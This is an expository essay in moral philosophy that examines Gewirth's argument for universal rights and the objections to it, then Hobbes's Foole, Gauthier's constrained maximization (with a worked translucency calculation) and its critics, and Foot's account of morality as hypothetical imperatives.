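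Williams develops this possibility in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. He agrees that a rational agent needs freedom and will oppose attempts to remove it, though he denies that wanting something always involves thinking it good. He also agrees that if Caligula were making rules for everyone, he would not make one that let people interfere with him. But Williams asks why Caligula must make any rule. When a legal system has no rule on a matter, that can amount to permission, but where there is no law at all, the absence of a rule neither permits nor forbids anything. Williams quotes the egoist Max Stirner, who wrote that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down.

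Gewirth considered an amoralist who refuses to use words like "right" and "ought", and argued that nobody can avoid them entirely. If the amoralist's life is in danger and only one action will save him, he must accept "I ought to do this". He must then accept "I ought to be free to do this", and therefore "other people ought not to stop me".

The last inference is the weak one. Suppose two castaways find a single bottle of water, and each will die without it. Each can think "I ought to get the water" and "I need the other man not to stop me" without thinking that the other man ought to stand aside. Gewirth says these oughts are prudential, meaning they rest on the speaker's own interests. In that sense, the second man ought to let the first drink if the first is to live. But this ought is end-relative, and it gives the second man no reason to hold back.

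Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right to something differs from claiming to need it, want it or benefit from it. A claim to a right, he argued, makes sense only in a society with established rules about who is entitled to what. Making such a claim elsewhere would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money. Since not every society has had such rules, he concluded that the idea of a right cannot be part of what it is to be a rational agent.

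Gewirth's reply to a similar point by Golding partly answers this. He argues that a claim to a right does not depend on the agreement of the people it is addressed to, because slaves have claimed a right to freedom even when their masters recognised no such right. He is right about that, but slaves who say they have a right to be free normally mean that slavery is wrong, not just that it frustrates their purposes. So the example doesn't show that a right can rest on the speaker's purposes alone, and MacIntyre's distinction between needs and rights still holds even if his historical claim is false.

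### Beyleveld's defence

The fullest defence of Gewirth comes from the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld. In *Williams' False Dilemma* (2013), he argues that Williams attacked a different argument from Gewirth's. On his account, Gewirth's argument rests on the instrumental principle, which Beyleveld reads with wide scope, rather than on the fact that agents *want* freedom. He holds that anyone who rejects this principle fails to understand what it is to act for a purpose.

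An agent can usually comply with the principle by giving up the end. But every purpose requires freedom and well-being, so changing purposes does not remove the need for them. Beyleveld concludes that an agent ought to defend his freedom and well-being unless he is willing to suffer damage to his general ability to act. Ana may therefore smoke if she accepts the damage. This also answers Williams's question of why Caligula should claim a right to freedom and not to the success of each of his projects. He can drop a project and remain an agent, but he needs freedom for whatever he does instead.

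Beyleveld then considers the attitudes an agent could take to interference he does not want. He could regard it as:

- required;
- positively permitted, so that others have a right to interfere;
- neither permitted nor forbidden, as Williams suggests;
- impermissible.

Beyleveld argues that an agent has to oppose interference, and that this is consistent only with regarding interference as forbidden. Someone who regards it as neither permitted nor forbidden leaves himself free not to oppose it, and an agent does not have that freedom.

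This argument does not show that a requirement on the agent creates one for other people. The first castaway may be required to resist any attempt to take the bottle, because he cannot live without it. But that requirement applies only to his own actions, so he can accept it and still regard the other man's attempt as neither permitted nor forbidden. Beyleveld grants that the ought addressed to other people is relative to the agent's purposes and not to theirs, so he needs a further reason why they should take notice of it.

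### From one agent's right to everyone's

Suppose line 5 is true after all. Caligula might try to avoid line 6 by saying that he has a right to freedom because he is the emperor. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), a course handout, illustrates Gewirth's answer with someone who claims rights only because he is American or male. Such a person implies that he would have no rights if he lacked that feature. But lines 1 to 5 don't mention that feature, and they would lead him to claim the right without it. So he must accept that being an agent is enough to give him the right, and therefore that every agent has it.

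Williams accepts this last step, and it is sound if being an agent is enough to give someone a right. What follows for Caligula depends on the kind of right line 5 established. If it means only that others ought to leave him alone relative to his purposes, then the general version is that others ought to leave each agent alone relative to that agent's purposes. Caligula can accept this and go on torturing people. He agrees that his victims are as rational in demanding their freedom as he is in demanding his, but he has no more reason to comply with their demand than they had to comply with his. Line 6 gives him a duty only if it is about what he ought to do whatever his purposes are, and then line 5 must already have been about what other people ought to do whatever theirs are. An argument that used a prudential right in line 5 and a moral right in line 6 would be invalid.

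The computer-checked proof avoids this change of meaning by assuming more at the start. In 2018, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller proved that each agent has a right from her own standpoint. The later proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, adds the stronger result that every agent has a right from every standpoint. The file describes even the 2018 step from "I" to everyone as purely logical, with no universal moral principle involved. The rules of inference are purely logical, but the obligation axiom already applies to everyone from every standpoint. Even from Caligula's standpoint, what is necessarily good for his victim creates an obligation. An egoist would accept the axiom, if at all, only for what is good for himself, and with that restriction the stronger result no longer follows.

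Beyleveld tries to derive other people's rights without this assumption. He imagines two agents, Albert and Brenda. Albert must defend his own freedom because he is an agent, and he must recognise that Brenda has to defend hers for the same reason. If he interferes with her, she cannot do what he agrees she ought to do. Beyleveld concludes that Albert ought not to interfere.

One objection is that Albert could lock Brenda up and then say that she no longer ought to defend her freedom, since she can't, just as we would say if an earthquake had prevented her. Beyleveld replies that Albert's interference is willed, unlike an earthquake. By interfering, Albert puts his own will above Brenda's in deciding what happens to her, although he has to accept that her will is the supreme authority over her own person.

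But Albert probably does not have to accept this. He has to agree that Brenda ought to defend herself, for the same kind of reason that applies to him, but this does not make her reason one of his own. Similarly, the castaways have the same kind of reason to reach for the bottle, and neither has to give way to the other.

Beyleveld also supposes that Albert chooses to give Brenda's needs the same importance as his own. Albert would then have to grant her a right to freedom. Beyleveld infers that the importance Albert already gives his own needs must amount to claiming a right. A simpler explanation is that someone who cares about Brenda's freedom as much as his own will not want to take it from her. If Albert cared about her hunger as much as his own, he would share his food with her, but he is not claiming a right to be fed when he eats because he is hungry.

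Beyleveld (2012), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, acknowledges that Gewirth's claim has met with "widespread scepticism". The scepticism seems justified, because each version of the argument assumes at some point that one agent's needs already make a claim on another. Golding thought that self-interested amoralists could instead come to speak of rights by agreeing on rules for a task that none of them could complete alone. These rights would depend on the agreement, and each party would need a reason to keep it.

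## Can self-interest give an agent reason to keep agreements when breaking them pays?

Gewirth tried to show that an agent's own needs already commit him to the rights of others. Basing obligations on agreement seems easier, because even Caligula might accept limits on what he does in exchange for limits on what others do to him. But an agreement restrains people only if they keep it, and they often have to do their part after they have received the benefits.

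Hume described two neighbouring farmers, here called Ruth and Peter. Peter's corn is ripe today and Ruth's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain if Ruth helped Peter today and he helped her tomorrow. But neither cares about the other, and once Peter's corn is in the barn, he will gain nothing from a day's work for Ruth. Ruth foresees this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the story as an early version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the parties take turns. In the standard version, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do.

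### Hobbes and the Foole

Suppose Ruth has helped after all, and Peter must decide whether to help her. Thomas Hobbes considered this kind of decision in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*. His "Foole" makes agreements because they are useful and breaks them when breaking them is more useful. The Foole admits that people call this unjust, but asks whether injustice might sometimes agree with the reason "which dictateth to every man his own good", especially when the gain would put him beyond anyone's power to punish him. One example is an heir who kills his father to get the crown.

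Hobbes sets aside promises that neither side has begun to keep and that nobody can enforce. But where one party has already performed, as Ruth has, he argues that it is against reason for the other to break the agreement. We judge whether an action was reasonable by what the agent could foresee, not by how it turned out. Nobody can defend himself without allies, and a man who breaks his agreements declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Others will accept him into their society only by mistake, and he can't reasonably count on their mistakes. Hobbes gives a similar answer about seizing a crown. The attempt will probably fail, and if it succeeds it teaches others to do the same to the new king.

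This is good advice for most people most of the time, but Peter does not have to declare anything. If Ruth is about to move abroad and nobody else knows about their arrangement, he can break his word at almost no risk. A swindler with a long record of success even has evidence that he can count on other people's mistakes. So Hobbes gives Peter a reason to keep the agreement only if keeping it is likely to serve him better, and the Foole never denied that people should keep agreements in such cases.

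### A disposition to cooperate

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole even in cases where breaking an agreement pays. As Margaret Moore quotes him, he wanted to generate morality "from the non-moral premises of rational choice". He started with people who take no interest in each other's interests and asked which *disposition* serves such a person best.

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A "straightforward maximizer" always does whatever benefits him most, given what others are doing. A "constrained maximizer" keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer. "Defector" and "cooperator" are shorter names for the two. Suppose that the payoffs when two people meet are:

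- 1 for exploiting a partner who cooperates;
- 2/3 each if both cooperate;
- 1/3 each if neither does;
- 0 for being exploited.

Defecting adds 1/3 to an agent's payoff whatever the partner does, so it may seem better to be a defector. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's reply that this reasoning assumes partners treat cooperators and defectors alike, when cooperators do not cooperate with people they recognise as defectors. If everyone's disposition were completely visible, a defector would get 1/3 from everybody, while a cooperator would get 2/3 from other cooperators and 1/3 from defectors.

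### How well must people read each other?

Real people can partly hide their dispositions. Gauthier calls them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions with less than certainty but better than by guessing. His calculation for such people uses three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the chance that two cooperators who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a cooperator who meets a defector will fail to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.
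- *r* is the share of cooperators in the population.

A cooperator can expect at least the 1/3 that people get without cooperation, apart from two adjustments. With probability *rp*, she meets another cooperator and they recognise each other, which adds 1/3. With probability (1 − *r*)*q*, she meets a defector who exploits her, which costs her 1/3. So:

Cooperator's expected payoff = 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

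A defector also starts from 1/3. With probability *rq*, he meets a cooperator and exploits her, which adds 2/3:

Defector's expected payoff = 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

If we subtract 1/3 from both and multiply by 3, the cooperator does better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*. Moving the *q* terms to one side gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, and dividing by *rq* gives the condition:

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

When half the population are cooperators, *p* must be more than three times *q*. As the share of cooperators approaches 100%, the threshold for *p*/*q* falls towards 2, because an agent gains twice as much by exploiting someone as by cooperating with them. The table shows the expected payoffs when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4.

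| Share of cooperators | *p*/*q* must exceed | Cooperator expects | Defector expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

With these abilities, being a cooperator benefits an agent only if more than a third of the population are cooperators already. The first few cooperators would be worse off, so self-interest can sustain cooperation more easily than it can start it. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from mutual cooperation were 1/2 instead of 2/3, *p* would have to be more than six times *q* in a population with equal numbers of cooperators and non-cooperators.

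To get from this inequality to a reason for Peter to help Ruth, Gauthier needs three premises besides self-interest (which itself goes beyond the instrumental principle if it tells people to provide for desires they don't yet have):

- People can see enough of each other's dispositions for the inequality to hold.
- If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to do what the disposition leads to.
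- People bargain from a fair starting point.

### Are dispositions visible enough?

A person would do best by seeming trustworthy while remaining ready to defect. Gauthier thought people too translucent to manage this reliably. Capraro and Halpern (2016), who use translucency to explain why people cooperate, give his view some support by pointing out that a partner may sense a defector's guilt, and that deception has bodily signs such as enlarged pupils.

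But the inequality requires people to be good at reading each other, not just better than chance. In the laboratory experiments in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people who intended to defect were more likely to be chosen as partners than people who intended to cooperate when no institutions made it likely that people would play with cooperators. In conditions like these, *p* is unlikely to be even twice *q*. Neighbours who have known each other for years may do better. Gauthier also argues that people who want the benefits of cooperation should train themselves to detect insincerity, and that neglecting this is what would really be irrational.

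The model faces further difficulties. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) argues that each person must be able to detect dispositions, and that how well each person can do so must be common knowledge. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the calculation may apply only to one person entering a population that simply follows rules. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, nobody can treat the share of cooperators as fixed.

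Even if agents could see each other's dispositions completely, self-interest would not favour exactly the one Gauthier wanted. Peter Danielson wrote programs that could read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs could loop endlessly, each trying to work out what the other would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an approximation of Gauthier's cooperator did well against many opponents, but another program did equally well against most of them and better against those that cooperated with everyone, because it exploited them. Self-interest therefore seems to favour cheating people who are too trusting to retaliate, which few people would call moral.

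### Does a rational disposition make its acts rational?

Suppose the inequality holds and Peter has become a cooperator. Ruth has brought in his corn and is leaving the country, so he would now do better to stay at home than to help her. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's explanation of why helping her is still rational. It is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate because it brings the highest payoff one can practically get, and once a person has it, it is rational to act morally towards others who share it.

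Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it. In a case he names after the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view these acts are rational, since they come from an advantageous disposition.

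Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are useful, because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit then changed the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now have only bad effects, but Gauthier's principle still implies that they are rational, which is very hard to believe.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, raises the problem without any madness. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will receive the money before the time comes to drink, and you may keep it even if you change your mind. But by tomorrow afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking, and if you can see this now, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Peter is in a similar position, since he gets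 the benefit before he has to do his part.

Gauthier later replied that you should drink. He held that a rational person carries out a plan if she can expect to do better by completing it than she would have by never adopting it. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Likewise, Peter does better by exchanging help with Ruth than he would have without their agreement, so he should help her. This view also explains why it can be rational to abandon a plan that has gone badly wrong.

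Parfit tests a principle of this kind with two people stranded on a desert island, each able to see the other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other obeys him. The other makes herself disposed to ignore all threats, which protects her freedom and at one point saves her life. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so she will soon be free if she hands over the coconut. Even if ignoring his threat means death now, her disposition has made her life better overall, because without it she would have died earlier. The principle therefore implies that she should keep the coconut.

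Gauthier could avoid this result by saying that it is rational to act on a disposition only while *having* it is in one's interest. But then he would lose his answer to the Foole, because being trustworthy served Peter only until his corn was in. It would not help to say that Peter has become too trustworthy to break his word, since, as Parfit points out, the strength of a disposition may excuse an act without making it rational.

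Gauthier also argued that people do better by their own standards if they accept his theory of rationality than if they try to maximise with every act. Stephen Darwall explains that Gauthier took this as a reason to revise the standard theory. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, its recommendation to believe Gauthier's theory gives that theory no support. A belief can be useful without being true, as Gauthier recognised when he imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality.

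David Lewis made a related objection about nuclear deterrence, arguing that it might be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate after deterrence has failed. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit replied that such a policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. Parfit is right about Peter too. Ruth helped because Peter was trustworthy yesterday, and nothing he does today can change whether she helped. Gauthier has shown that self-interest can give Peter a reason to become trustworthy, but not that it still gives him a reason to help.

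### Who bargains, and from where?

Gauthier's cooperators accept only terms that are nearly fair. If someone were known to accept any terms that left her slightly better off, others would have reason to offer her very little. To decide what is fair, Gauthier measures the share of its greatest possible gain that each party gives up, and chooses the outcome that makes the largest of these concessions as small as possible. If Ruth and Peter have £90 of extra harvest to divide, and either could in principle have taken it all, each gives up half and receives £45.

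This formula measures gains from wherever the parties begin. Suppose Peter stole half of Ruth's tools last winter. She may still gain by bargaining with him, but the terms will reflect the theft. Gauthier therefore adds a condition, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may enter the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the resulting dilemma. If the condition is a moral norm, the agreement does not explain where all moral norms come from. Without such a condition, the parties may simply divide things according to what each can threaten. Gauthier answers that people will not willingly comply with a bargain that rests on coercion. This gives Peter a good reason to return the tools if he needs Ruth's willing cooperation, but not if he can easily force her to comply.

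In 2013 Gauthier gave up the idea that the parties are maximisers who bargain, and described them instead as rational cooperators. They look for an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Among such outcomes, they choose the one in which the person who gets the smallest share of their possible gain gets as large a share as possible. Gauthier did not mean to add any motive besides self-interest, but he did change the conception of rational action, and the Foole can reject the new conception as easily as he rejected morality.

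Even a fair bargain includes only people who can help or harm the others. On this kind of theory, it is irrational to treat powerless people as equals, because the others gain nothing by it. This objection applies to some severely disabled people, the global poor and animals.

Lawrence Becker replies that many disabled people already contribute or could do so with suitable help, and that everyone might want insurance against becoming disabled. But healthy people have little self-interested reason to pay the same premiums as people who already need care. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on others can contribute by building trust. This would extend protection to more people, but each person's protection would still depend on what she contributes. Andrew Cohen suggests that someone might refuse to join an agreement unless it also protects his dog. The dog's protection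 would then last only as long as a person with bargaining power cared enough to insist on it.

### Foot's volunteers

Becoming trustworthy might change what Peter cares about. If he comes to value honest dealing for its own sake, breaking his word to Ruth would frustrate one of his own ends. His reason to help her would then come from valuing honest dealing, not from the benefits that led him to value it.

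In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot proposed that moral reasons depend on concerns like this. Moral rules apply to everyone, just as a club's rule applies to a member who is about to resign. But they give reasons only to people who care about what the rules protect, or whose interests the rules serve. A man who sees no reason to obey them, she wrote, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". For Foot, a person acts irrationally when he defeats his own purposes, and an immoral action need not do that.

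Many people feel that morality binds them in some stronger sense. Foot suspected that this feeling comes from how strictly we teach morality. A person can feel as if she is falling without believing that she is moving down. Likewise, she can feel that she *has* to do something even though she is under no special kind of necessity to do it.

Foot argues that people who accept moral rules on these terms need not be only out for themselves. They can simply want others to do well, and someone can act justly because he loves truth and liberty. She traces the worry that they are selfish to Kant's belief that every action not done from duty aims at the agent's own pleasure or happiness. Honesty is harder to explain in the rare cases where no good seems likely to come of it, but a person who wants to live openly and in good faith with his neighbours has a reason to be honest even then. Peter would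 have such a reason even though Ruth is leaving and nobody would find out.

Foot's view keeps more of ordinary morality than the Foole's. People who care about suffering have reason to help those who can never repay them, so her view avoids Gauthier's problem about the powerless. We can still call Caligula wicked, and anyone who cares about his victims has reason to stop him.

We lose the claim that Caligula must himself have a reason to stop. Kant would say that he *ought* to care about his victims. Foot agrees that this is a correct use of the moral "ought", but denies that it gives him a reason to start caring. She assumes that reasons depend on an agent's desires or interests. Anyone persuaded by Parfit's example of future agony has grounds to doubt that assumption, and Foot later gave up the comparison with etiquette.

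We also lose any guarantee that people who care about morality now will go on caring. Foot thought this less alarming than it sounds. During the siege of Leningrad, only the loyalty of other citizens protected each person from the German army, yet people were not troubled by the thought that others might not have been loyal. She suggested that we might have less reason to fear defection if people thought of themselves as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice". Leningrad shows that people can rely on a shared devotion that reason does not require, but it is less reassuring for Caligula's victims, who are in the power of someone without that devotion.
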